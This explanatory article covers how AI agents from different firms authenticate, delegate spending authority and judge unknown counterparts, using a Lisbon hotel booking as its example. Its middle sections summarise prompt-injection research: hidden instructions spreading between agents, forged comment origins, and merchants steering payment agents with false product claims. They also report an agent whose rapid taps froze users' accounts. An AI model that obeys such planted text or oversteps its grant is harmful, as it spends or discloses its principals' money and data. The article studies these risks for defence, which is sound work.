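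This could work well between A and B if B already accepts A's logins. It doesn't help C, which has no relationship with A or its identity provider. The grant also starts with proof that a particular person logged in, so it doesn't easily suit an agent that restocks supplies overnight for a whole department. The specification was still a draft in its May 2026 revision.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

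Both methods require a server to issue a new token whenever an agent passes on work. If B's agent starts three helpers to compare prices, it has to contact the server three times. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid this by letting anyone who holds a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer.

They rely on a keyed hash, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short tag. Nobody can feasibly compute the tag without the key, or work backwards from the tag to the key. A's server chooses a secret key *K* and an identifier for the token, and computes the first tag:

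*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

To add a condition *c*₁, such as "at most 600 euros", B's agent uses the first tag as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

It passes on the identifier, the condition and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀. C's agent can add more conditions in the same way, but it cannot remove the 600-euro condition without *s*₀. When the token comes back, A's server uses *K* to recompute every tag, compares the last tag with the one in the token, and checks that the request satisfies all the conditions.

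Only someone with *K* can verify a macaroon, so C cannot check one from A without asking A. Biscuit, a newer format, uses digital signatures instead. Each part of the token includes a public key for checking the signature on the next part, so anyone with A's public key can verify the whole token. C could therefore check it without asking A, which suits a chain of firms that have little contact with each other. In their basic form, however, both macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens.

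These formats are two ways of enforcing a rule called attenuation. Let *P*ᵢ be the set of actions that the grant at hop *i* allows, and *t*ᵢ the time when it expires. The rule requires, at every hop, that

*P*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *t*ᵢ.

The next agent may take only actions that the previous agent could have taken, and the new grant must expire no later than the old one.

In the Lisbon booking, suppose that A lets B's agent spend its money and that B passes part of this authority to C at 17:30, for ten minutes:

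| Grant | Maximum | Where | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 900 euros | any hotel in Lisbon | 18:00 |
| B to C | 600 euros | one named hotel | 17:40 |

When C's agent charges the room, A's payment provider checks the charge against both grants. A charge of 590 euros from the named hotel at 17:35 passes. A charge of 640 euros fails because B's grant doesn't allow it, even though A's does. If B had made its grant at 17:55, C would have had only five minutes to charge the room, since A's grant ends at 18:00.

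Software can enforce the rule by comparing each new grant with the previous one, but then it has to work out whether "a four-star hotel in Baixa" is narrower than "a business hotel in central Lisbon". Macaroons and Biscuit avoid the comparison by keeping all the conditions and requiring each action to satisfy all of them, as PolicyMaker did in 1996. If B wrote "at most 1,200 euros" into its grant, A's limit of 900 would remain in the token and still apply. The payment provider must understand every condition, and should refuse the charge if it doesn't.

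### Two grants of 600 euros

Suppose B's agent authorizes two sub-agents to spend up to 600 euros each, so that they can try different hotels at the same time. Each grant is narrower than A's grant of 900 euros, so both obey the rule, but together they allow 1,200 euros. If both sub-agents book a room, A's provider sees two charges that each satisfy every condition, and A pays for both.

Attenuation compares a grant with the one it came from, but not with other grants from the same source. It also checks each action separately, so it does not count repeated bookings under a single grant.

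One solution is to split the budget so that the sub-agents' limits add up to no more than 900 euros. B could give them 450 each, but then neither could book a 600-euro room. It could give them 600 and 300, but it would have to guess which one will find the better hotel. If one finishes without spending anything, its share sits unused until B reassigns it. B also has to make sure each sub-agent spends its share only once.

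The alternative is a shared counter, with which sub-agents must reserve the price before each booking. The counter starts at 900, approves the first request for 600, and rejects the second because only 300 remains. It has to handle requests one at a time, or two that arrive together could both succeed. Every sub-agent then needs a live connection to the counter, which loses some of the convenience of narrowing a token without contacting anyone. If the counter fails, the sub-agents must either stop booking or continue without an enforced limit.

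A's payment provider is the obvious place to keep a running count of spending, because every charge to A's account passes through it. Other totals are harder to track. If A allows B to share the traveller's passport details with at most two hotels, there may be no single system that every disclosure passes through.

### Signed mandates

South, Marro and colleagues proposed a more complete way to prove delegated authority in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect with separate tokens for the user, the agent, and the delegation from one to the other, so that a service can check who gave the authority, who received it, and what its limits are. No payment provider could check an instruction such as "book me something reasonable in Lisbon", so they suggest translating such instructions into structured rules that people can audit. This makes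 the limits enforceable, though the translation can still miss what the person meant.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a more detailed design for payments, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. Version 0.2 of the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, uses signed statements called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies that process the payment what the agent may pay.

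If the employee is present, she sees the final price and approves it. If she isn't, she approves a set of limits in advance, and the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which might allow one room from a list of hotels for at most 900 euros, until 18:00.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows her the terms and collects her approval, after which the software signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so a thief would also need the agent's private key to use them.
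3. The agent chooses a room, and the merchant signs the details of the purchase.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this purchase and sends them with the open ones. A fingerprint of the merchant's signed details links the payment to the purchase.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within the limits. The specification requires them to use ordinary deterministic code for this, even if they run AI agents themselves.

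The merchant can also refuse to proceed until the employee returns and confirms. After the sale, everyone holds signed records they can use as evidence in a dispute.

The strength of this evidence depends on who signed the mandate. The protocol allows the agent's provider to sign on the user's behalf if the provider is on the merchant's list of trusted companies. In that case, the mandate shows only that the provider claims the user agreed.

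AP2 also has the problem of the two grants. It forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until the agent has received a rejection of the previous one, because otherwise the agent could use one approval for several purchases. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so relying on the agent to follow this rule is weak protection. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a budget limit for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly, and it notes that whoever checks such a mandate must keep track of its earlier uses, which is in effect the shared counter.

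The Lisbon booking also requires B's agent to hand its authority to C's, and AP2 defines no way to do this. The current specification describes handing a mandate from one shopping agent to another as possible in principle but out of scope. A's agent could still use AP2 to buy a room from a hotel.

### Who may sign for firm A?

A mandate with the employee's own signature shows that she approved the booking. It doesn't show that she may commit firm A to paying for it. On 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed how well governments' existing systems answer questions of this kind. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports four ratings:

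| What a service must establish | Rating | Lisbon equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of the person who approves | strong | she is the employee she claims to be |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | partial | the agent is working for A |
| That someone may represent a company | weak | she may spend A's money |
| That the action is within the agent's authority | "to be built" | A allowed this room at this price |

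These are one specialist's judgements about public services, and private firms may do better with partners they know well. But the pattern fits the technical standards, which provide very reliable ways to check a login but much less for checking whether someone may act for a company. According to Biometric Update, proof of that authority often rests on administrative records alone, and a booking agent can do little with a paper file. The same report mentions work on verifiable identifiers for legal entities, which software could check.

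Eichholtzer also listed what every grant should record: who the principal is, who made the grant, who received it, which acts it permits and within what limits, its current status, and whether the recipient may pass it on. The grant should also state whether the recipient can act alone or only jointly with someone else, as with the countersigned $5,000 purchase order of 1996.

A service can check such a grant against its own records, query an official source, or accept signed evidence that the agent carries. For example, online services can query Finland's Suomi.fi service to check in real time whether one person may act for another person or an organisation. A query gives C an up-to-date answer, but only if A or a government runs a service that C can reach. Signed evidence works without a connection, but it may be out of date by the time C reads it.

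### Pausing to ask for permission

Even if A writes its grant carefully, an agent will sometimes need to do something the grant doesn't cover. Suppose the hotel demands a non-refundable deposit of 120 euros, and A said nothing about deposits. Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol lets an agent pause a task and report that it needs authorization. C's agent would pause its task for B. B's agent can then pause its task for A, and the request travels up the chain to the employee, who approves the deposit.

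The protocol does not specify what her answer permits. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, by AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, quotes the working draft of the A2A specification, which "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the resulting permission. C's agent might receive a token or only a message that says "approved". The draft also does not define whether the approval would still apply if the hotel raised the deposit to 140 euros in the meantime, or if C wanted to use it for a second room. It forbids agents to treat the pause as permission. They also may not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task, unless the agent's software, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol defines it that way.

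This omission is deliberate and defensible, since a hospital and a travel agency will want different rules. But if B and C each define approvals in their own way, neither can reliably check the other's.

A2A also has no standard field in which the caller names the operation it wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text of the message. Software can check an MCP request by comparing the tool's name with a list of permitted tools, but it can't check an A2A message this way. AGNTCY suggests an extension through which the caller declares the operation. The receiving agent would have to use this declaration only to narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a caller could give itself new ones by declaring them.

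According to AGNTCY, a proper permission would tie together the agent's identity, the particular task, the allowed actions and resources, limits on passing the permission on, proof that the agent holds its key, and a short lifetime. AGNTCY's software does not issue such permissions yet. It can enforce standing rules about which tools an agent may use and which uses need a person's approval. But a rule that lets the purchasing agent book hotels allows both the booking for the Lisbon trip and one that nobody asked for.

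### Too many requests

People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned at an industry conference that year that policies for agents must avoid this "consent exhaustion". Another speaker, Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov, said some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them. If each agent asked three questions a day, its owner would face more than 300 requests daily. Chains of agents make this worse, because each firm in the chain can have its own reasons to ask for approval. Attackers can also exploit this fatigue by sending requests until somebody taps "approve", as already happens with login prompts on phones.

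The objection is strong against designs in which a person approves every step, but weaker against those that rarely require approval. The World Bank advises writing consent screens in plain language and requiring human confirmation for high-risk acts. AP2's open mandates let the employee approve the limits once, and ID-JAG removes the approval screen by having an administrator set a policy.

All of these reduce the number of questions by making each answer cover more. An employee who approves "hotels up to 900 euros" for a month won't be asked about the Lisbon room, or about the nine other rooms that a faulty agent books. A's best choice probably depends on what it could lose. It might let agents make refundable bookings under 200 euros without asking, keep a running total, and send the employee only the exceptions. When she gets a request, she needs to see the task she gave and the action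 the agent now proposes, because she can't judge C's request for a deposit without knowing which trip it is for.

A also has to be sure that a person gave the approval. Forrest argued that a passkey or password can't show this, because an agent with access to one could approve its own request. His company has released software that requires a live image of the person's face, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the problem exists for any agent that can use its owner's accounts. A face check would show that the employee was there when the request was approved, though she could still have approved it without reading it.

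## What if a properly identified agent is manipulated or misbehaves?

Suppose the Lisbon request passes every check described so far. B's server has verified that A's purchasing agent sent it, and an employee authorized to spend A's money has signed a grant for 900 euros. The booking can still go wrong, because a program with valid credentials can use them for the wrong purpose.

Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company sold time on its computers, and its customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system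 let it overwrite the billing records.

The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and nobody had stolen a password. The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and it used the company's authority to write to a file that the customer had chosen. Hardy proposed replacing the file's name with a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer could not have supplied a capability for the billing file because they had no permission to write to it.

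Grants that travel with a request apply much the same idea to agents. But capabilities depend on the program knowing which permission belongs to which request. Unlike the compiler, which could only misuse a file name, a language model can mistake any text it reads for new instructions. If C's agent holds A's grant while it reads a hotel's listing, it may spend A's money as the listing suggests.

### An attacker, a dishonest operator, or neither

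When an agent with good credentials misbehaves, an outsider may have planted text that the agent obeyed, or the operator may be dishonest. For example, B might take a commission from one hotel and instruct its agent to recommend that hotel to everyone. A filter for malicious text would find nothing because nobody has tricked B's agent, so A has to rely on its contract or on B's reputation. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker or a dishonest operator. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2025 incident in which users told a phone agent to grab tickets, and it tapped the screen so fast that messaging and payment services froze their accounts.

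C receives the same valid signature in all of these cases.

### Messages that contain someone else's instructions

Authentication lets C's agent verify which agent sent a message, but not who wrote the words in it. B's agent may have copied a paragraph from a hotel's website into its request. If that paragraph contains a hidden command and C's model follows it, the hotel has given C's agent an order under B's name.

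*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains why manipulation can spread between agents. Many systems have a coordinating agent that gives instructions to sub-agents, which carry them out without checking them independently. A manipulated agent can put harmful instructions into its ordinary output, and each agent that obeys can pass them on. The survey reports one experiment in which a single image, given to one agent, spread this way to more than a million others. The attacker does not need access to the connection between agents, so encrypting and signing the messages does not stop the spread.

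An Agent Card creates the same risk before any task begins. When A's agent looks for a travel agent, its software may give the model descriptions from several cards and ask it to choose. A dishonest publisher can correctly sign a card whose description pushes the model towards the publisher's agent or asks for data the task doesn't require. Shi and colleagues cite studies of the same weakness in tool descriptions, which attackers used to trigger unintended calls or bias the agent's choice of tool. A's developers can reduce the risk by using ordinary code to filter the cards by address, skill and login method, and by giving the model as little of the free text as possible.

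Telling the model to obey only certain senders is weak protection if the sender's name reaches it as text, like the rest of the message. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested coding agents that read comments on a code-hosting site. The attackers forged a comment's origin so that the agent took the comment for a suggestion from the project's maintainer. All three agents asked the user before running a command, but their explanations repeated the false origin, so the user would probably approve. In the Lisbon booking, the software that checked B's signature should therefore record the sender somewhere that message text cannot alter, and any approval screen should take the name from that record.

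### Do agents obey other agents more readily than people?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 language models install malicious software on a test machine. They delivered the instructions in three ways. In the first test, a user gave them directly to an agent. In the second, an agent found them in hidden text inside a document. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the instructions to a second agent, which could run commands. The attack worked on 17 models through the user, 15 through the document and all 18 through the other agent, including three that had resisted at least one of the first two routes.

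The difference is less certain than these figures suggest. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once in up to 18 attempts, so the figures don't show how often it failed. The gap is wider in their success rates for individual wordings. The best wording for documents succeeded 78 percent of the time, and the best one for messages between agents succeeded every time. But the second agent's only job was to execute its caller's instructions, so it may have obeyed for that reason and might have done the same for a human caller. The experiment therefore shows that this common arrangement is dangerous, but not that models have a general preference for other agents.

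A follow-up test on three of the models supports this reading. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the second agent's general access to the machine with a tool that only checks whether another computer responds. The attack still worked through users and documents, but it failed on all three models when it came from another agent, because the receiving agent extracted the computer's address and ignored the rest. The attack worked again on all three when the tool was a file search that can also launch other programs, so the tool's capabilities mattered more than the source of the request.

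Other experiments also fail to show that messages from agents are the most dangerous route. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks on a system of six agents succeeded 31 percent of the time through messages between agents and 43 percent of the time through tool output. Attacks that spread from agent to agent succeeded 28 percent of the time but did the most damage when they worked. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested a prompt meant to extract sensitive information over A2A, and it failed in all five trials. When the attackers repeated the prompt up to 15 times within a trial, it succeeded in three of five. Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that it is worth limiting repeated requests.

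Models seem to give different weight to text from different places. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, placed identical malicious instructions in different parts of an agent's surroundings. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in a project's documentation files as in its code or data files. The pattern varied between agents. Most failed attacks failed because the agent ignored the text, not because it recognised an attack. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will ignore commands in a message from B because it ignores them in a hotel listing.

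### Who speaks, who authorizes, who acts

The Lisbon booking involves several roles that are easy to confuse. B's agent passes messages along, someone at A approves the spending, and C's agent asks the payment system for the money. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe such systems with three separate relations:

- communication: which agents can deliver messages to which others;
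- authorization: which people or programs must sign before an action is approved;
- execution: which agents can request the action, and whether the tool that performs it checks the signatures first.

In one example, the official records list a 100-dollar expense claim as not approved, but an agent delivers a message saying it has been. The agent may deliver messages but not approve expenses, so its message should not count as approval. If the policy requires signatures from two of three approvers, an attacker who controls two of them can produce a valid proof of approval, but controlling one is not enough. Even with a valid proof, the claim is paid only if an agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the proof.

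The tool accepts a proof if the signatures cover this exact claim and action, the proof is recent enough, and the signers include a group that the policy allows. If 𝒬 is the collection of such groups, the smallest number of signers that an attacker must control is

κ = min |*Q*|, over all groups *Q* in 𝒬.

Zhu and colleagues call κ the authority cut. It is one if a single signature is enough and two if the policy requires two of three signatures. This number is meaningful only if the signers keep their keys separately and honest signers refuse to sign unsupported claims. If one administrator holds all three keys, an attacker who compromises that administrator controls every signer.

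Zhu and colleagues wrote tasks in pairs that showed the agent the same claim, which was true in one version and false in the other. The agent had no access to the official record. It could request the action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Zhu and colleagues counted requests separately from completed actions. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every model took part in every experiment. The main set of studies used 66,090 model calls.

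Changing the route a message took to the agent had little effect if the final text stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a clear difference of ten percentage points or more. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, the results depended on the model. Under one approval policy, switching between two routes reduced the rate of wrongful actions by 33.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, left Nemotron's unchanged, and raised Llama's by 6.7. The two routes differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of agents in the chain caused these changes.

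In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added authenticated evidence that someone had delegated authority to approve the claim. Claude and Nemotron then requested actions on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, with a similar increase for true claims. The models had no way to tell true claims from false ones, so the evidence made them more willing to act but no more accurate.

A later test separated the sender's identity from the delegated authority. The table shows how often each model requested an action when the claim was false. The last column comes from different tasks, in which the agent's proof of approval was invalid.

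| Model | Unsigned claim | Sender presented as verified | Invalid proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 0% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | no result | no result | 0.8% |

When Nemotron's rate dropped to zero, it also stopped acting on true claims, so the drop was not a clear improvement. Irrelevant information in the same format as an identity check instead raised its rate to 83.3 percent. So the label on a message can change a model's behavior in ways that its designer would not predict.

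The payment tool carried out none of the requests that had invalid proofs, because it is designed to reject them regardless of the model's behavior. After 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues showed the agents the current official record, and the agents chose a safe next step in all 257 responses.

But the tool cannot detect a false claim that has enough valid signatures. In a test with Llama, false claims got through every time the attacker controlled enough signers, and never otherwise. Requiring more signatures may also lead agents to request fewer justified actions. Under the two-of-three policy, Claude requested only 0.8 percent of the actions that were justified.

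The tasks were synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim their rates apply to real systems. They didn't vary all three relations together in any experiment, and they discarded an attempted end-to-end test because some of the forwarding agents had produced malformed messages. They tested the number of signers only on Llama because the other candidates failed a preliminary check. That check depended partly on the models' behaviour, so it may have excluded more cautious ones. The distinction between requests and completed actions is more reliable than any individual rate. For C, this means a model that often requests the wrong thing can still be safe to run if something else checks each request and no request can bypass the check.

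### Permissions stay fixed while reliability changes

At 14:00, A's purchasing agent has read only the employee's instructions. By 14:10 it has read a hundred hotel listings and messages from two other agents, any of which could have manipulated it. Its credential still permits a booking of up to 900 euros. Shi and colleagues call this the trust-authorization mismatch. A system usually sets an agent's permissions when the agent logs in, but the agent's reliability changes with everything it reads.

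They divide an agent's work into three stages. It forms beliefs from its instructions and whatever else it reads, it turns those beliefs into a plan, and it asks the system for permission to act. From their survey of the literature, they conclude that most defences work on the first two stages and neglect the last. (The survey gives its own size as more than 200 papers in one place, 87 in another and 81 in a third, which makes this conclusion harder to check.)

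Their proposal is to decide each permission at the time of the action. The system would estimate its trust in the agent's beliefs and plan, and allow the action only if

(trust in beliefs × trust in plan) / risk of action ≥ *θ*,

where *θ* is a safety threshold. Trust in beliefs would depend on where the information came from, how certain the model is, and whether it reaches the same conclusion when it reasons again. Risk would depend on how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how much else it could affect. The system would allow an action with a high score, ask a person about a middling one and block the rest.

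Shi and colleagues apply this to the phone agent that tapped too fast. They give the user's instruction a trust score of 1.0 and the purpose 0.9, but the plan only 0.2 because the taps came less than a tenth of a second apart. They put the risk at 0.9 because the agent was placing orders in payment apps. The result is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2. Android's ordinary permissions would have allowed the taps, since the user had given the agent control of the screen.

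The calculation works because the numbers were chosen to suit it. If the agent had tapped at a perfectly human speed and its plan had scored 1.0, the result would have been 1.0, still below the threshold. Under this formula, a well-behaved agent could not have bought a ticket on its own. Someone would have to calibrate these scores on real cases before a firm could rely on them.

They also argue mathematically, from the halting problem, that no program can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever take a forbidden action. This is a good reason not to expect a certificate of safe behaviour that covers every situation. Fixed permissions can still be useful, because a system can block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it without having predicted the attempt.

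The proposal is also much harder to apply between firms than on one phone. To score the beliefs of A's agent, B would need to know what that agent has read, and A2A deliberately keeps this private. A could calculate the score and send it to B, but B would have to trust A's calculation. It seems more practical for each firm to score its own agent, and for C to limit what it does based on any one message.

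### The attacker's hotel at 590 euros

A common reply is that nobody needs to trust the model, because a component outside it can check each action. This component, called a policy enforcement point, can refuse anything the grant does not allow. Zhu and colleagues' payment tool, for example, stopped every invalid request, however many the models made.

This reply is right about actions outside the grant. But suppose the attacker owns a real hotel in Lisbon and charges 590 euros for a poor room. The hotel's listing convinces B's agent that the cheaper hotels are full. B's agent then permits C's agent to spend up to 600 euros at this hotel, and C's agent books the room. A's payment provider checks the amount, the hotel's name and the time, and everything matches. Restricting the grant to one hotel has not helped, because the manipulated agent chose the hotel.

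Experiments with AP2, the payment protocol with signed mandates, show that this can happen. *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) reported that the mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning behind it. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about AP2 version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). They listed 48 threats and rated eight high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they demonstrated the high-risk threats on a system they built.

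Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often a merchant can steer a purchase. The merchant in their experiments had a verified identity but could write whatever it liked in its product descriptions. They ran AP2's published sample system with small Gemini models and tested three kinds of attack:

- The description told the shopping agent to look up another customer's payment method. This worked in 90 percent of 50 trials.
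- The description led the agent to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or changing a price. This worked in 56 percent of 50 trials.
- The description made a false factual claim, for instance that the cheaper product was no longer available. The agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3 percent of 90 trials.

Louck and colleagues reworded the first two attacks over several rounds. These rates come from the final round, so they describe a persistent attacker. In the first round, the two attacks worked in 32 and 14 percent of trials.

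Limits outside the model stopped some of these attacks. In AP2's own software, a list of permitted payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a price ceiling set at the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling missed all 597 unrequested extras because the total had not changed. Louck and colleagues' checks catch these extras by comparing the signed cart with the products the agent saw. But AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present left the limits empty, so a developer who copied it would get no protection from them.

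Louck and colleagues applied all the cart checks to 68 purchases that the false factual claim had changed, and the checks rejected none. Each cart contained a real product at its advertised price. The claim also contained no command, so training a model to ignore commands in web pages doesn't address it.

Choosing a better model helps, but B could not easily specify this in a contract. The false claim worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3 to 73.3 percent, and larger models were not reliably safer. It worked on GPT-5.5 in 41.1 percent of trials and on Claude Opus 5 in 1.2 percent. Claude avoided the unfamiliar expensive brand, suggested a third product, or asked the merchant whether the cheaper one was available. Asking helps if the description is out of date, but a dishonest merchant can repeat the lie.

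The way the text reached the model also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when testers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when the assistant read the strongest version on a web page.

For purchases that pass the cart checks, Louck and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm whenever the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated purchases. It also flagged the 16 legitimate purchases for which the user had not stated a budget, but not the 8 for which the user had.

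That exception matters for the Lisbon booking, because A did state a budget. If a limit of 900 euros counts as approval for anything cheaper, the attacker's room at 590 is booked without A seeing it. Louck and colleagues write in one place that a stated budget makes extra confirmation unnecessary, but in another that a purchase under a generous budget should still go to the user for approval. A would want the second version, though it would bring back some of the approval requests that the budget was meant to avoid. Neither version flags a bad hotel that matches the cheapest price.

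Checking the choice itself would require information from someone other than the seller. A's software could get prices from two independent booking services and ask the employee to review any room that costs much more than similar ones. Some payment designs hold the money until a separate evaluator agent has judged what the seller delivered, though Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker could compromise the evaluator too. A can also allow only refundable rates, so the employee has time to notice a wrong hotel and cancel. This limits the financial loss, but it can't undo disclosing a traveller's passport details to that hotel.

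## How can an agent judge a counterpart it has never met?

Spending limits and refundable rates reduce what A can lose on a bad booking, but they don't help B's agent choose a partner. Suppose B's agent needs someone to book the Lisbon room and finds C's agent in an online directory. C's card is validly signed with C's own key, but B has never dealt with C and knows nobody who has.

B could look for four kinds of evidence about how C will behave, and they differ in who loses money if the evidence is wrong.

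A registry or certifier may vouch for C. If it is mistaken, A or B usually bears the loss, because the certifier has promised only that it carried out certain checks. If C paid for the certificate, the certifier also has a reason to check less thoroughly.

C's past partners may report on it. A false report costs its author almost nothing, and the loss falls on whoever believed it.

C may post a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. C then pays for its misconduct, up to the size of the deposit, as long as somebody can establish what happened. If the judge of the dispute makes a mistake, an honest C may lose its deposit over a room that the hotel cancelled.

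Or an organisation may accept liability for what C's agent does, as when a card company reverses a disputed charge. Because the organisation pays if it misjudges C, it has a reason to investigate C first. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares the designs of several agent protocols and finds that AP2, the payment protocol with signed mandates, tends towards this approach. AP2 starts from a list of approved participants, and payment firms can use reversed charges to judge risk. Hu and Rong warn that such lists slow down newcomers and may concentrate power in the platforms that keep them.

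### Turning past conduct into a number

Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis was one of the first attempts to let software make this kind of judgement. Marsh represented trust as a number that an agent updates with experience. The number depends on the situation, so B's agent might trust C to quote prices but not to store passport details. The agent cooperates only if its trust exceeds a threshold, which rises with the risk.

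Later researchers looked for ways to calculate the number from a record of past dealings. Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system (2002) assumes that C has some fixed but unknown probability of handling a booking well. Before any evidence arrives, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* good outcomes and *f* bad ones, the estimate is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

With 8 good bookings and 2 bad ones, C scores 9/12, or 0.75. Adding 1 to the good bookings and 2 to the total prevents a single good booking from producing a perfect score. An agent with no history scores 0.5, and so does one with fifty good bookings and fifty bad, so B also needs to know how many bookings the score is based on.

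If C had 2 good bookings and 8 bad ones, it would score 0.25. It could get back to 0.5 with 6 good bookings in a row, or immediately by registering under a new name.

The assumption of a fixed probability is also doubtful. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014), which presents a related model, assumes that an agent's trustworthiness does not depend on incentives and that the agent treats all its partners alike. A swindler who serves small customers well to attract a large one violates both assumptions.

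### Weighting reports by the reporter

B has never dealt with C, so it needs reports from others, some of whom may be lying. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reporters with good reputations.

Each participant *i* subtracts its bad dealings with *j* from its good ones, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides by the total of its scores for everyone. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. Because the shares add up to one, nobody gains influence by exaggerating. The standing of *j* is

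*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ + *a* *p*ⱼ

The sum is everyone's trust in *j*, weighted by their own standing. The second term gives some standing to a few participants whom the designers trust in advance. *p*ⱼ is *j*'s share of that standing, which is zero if *j* is not one of them, and *a* sets how much this advance trust counts. Each standing depends on the others, so the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the results barely change.

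Suppose a hotel association and C have good reports only of each other, and two fake agents, X and Y, praise only each other. The designers trust the association in advance, and *a* is 0.2. The association ends up with a standing of 0.56 and C with 0.44. X and Y get zero, however often they praise each other.

Now suppose X deceives C and receives a tenth of C's trust. X and Y together end up with about 15 percent of all standing. Without any advance trust they would eventually have all of it, since standing would keep flowing from C to the pair and never come back. The method therefore depends on someone choosing the right participants to trust at the start. A file-sharing network can use its founders, but A, B and C would have to agree on a list, or each keep its own and get different answers about the same agent.

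### The price of a new name

X and Y are a small example of what Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), called a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities. He showed that such attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about the participants' resources and coordination. A trusted authority can in principle prevent them by certifying identities, but it has to ensure that each party gets only one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring this, and that in practice it requires a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive. Company registers partly meet this need for businesses, although one person can own many companies.

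A party can also use its identities one after another, dropping each when its record goes bad. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how this affects everyone else. If any newcomer might be a cheat with a new name, established participants treat all newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have proved themselves. In the paper's model, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation.

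B could impose these dues by changing the beta formula to (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 4), which starts unknown agents at 0.25 and removes most of the gain from re-registering. An honest new agent would then need eight good bookings in a row to reach 0.75, instead of two.

Friedman and Resnick considered two solutions. The first is an entry fee, which makes it reasonable to trust newcomers but excludes those who expect to earn less than the fee. The second is an issuer that gives each participant one free name, which the participant can't replace. Encryption could keep the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom, but the issuer would still have to recognise anyone who came back for a second name, which is the same problem Douceur described.

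### What the record of an AI agent describes

All of this was known before language-model agents existed, but these agents make fake identities more useful. Sellers who wanted convincing fake reviews used to need people to write them. Now an operator can cheaply start a thousand copies of an agent, and each can do small jobs, hold a conversation and write its own reviews.

Honest reviewers are less reliable too. If A's agent books a poor hotel because of a false listing, it may sincerely report that the booking went well. B would learn the truth only if the traveller's complaint were added to the same record.

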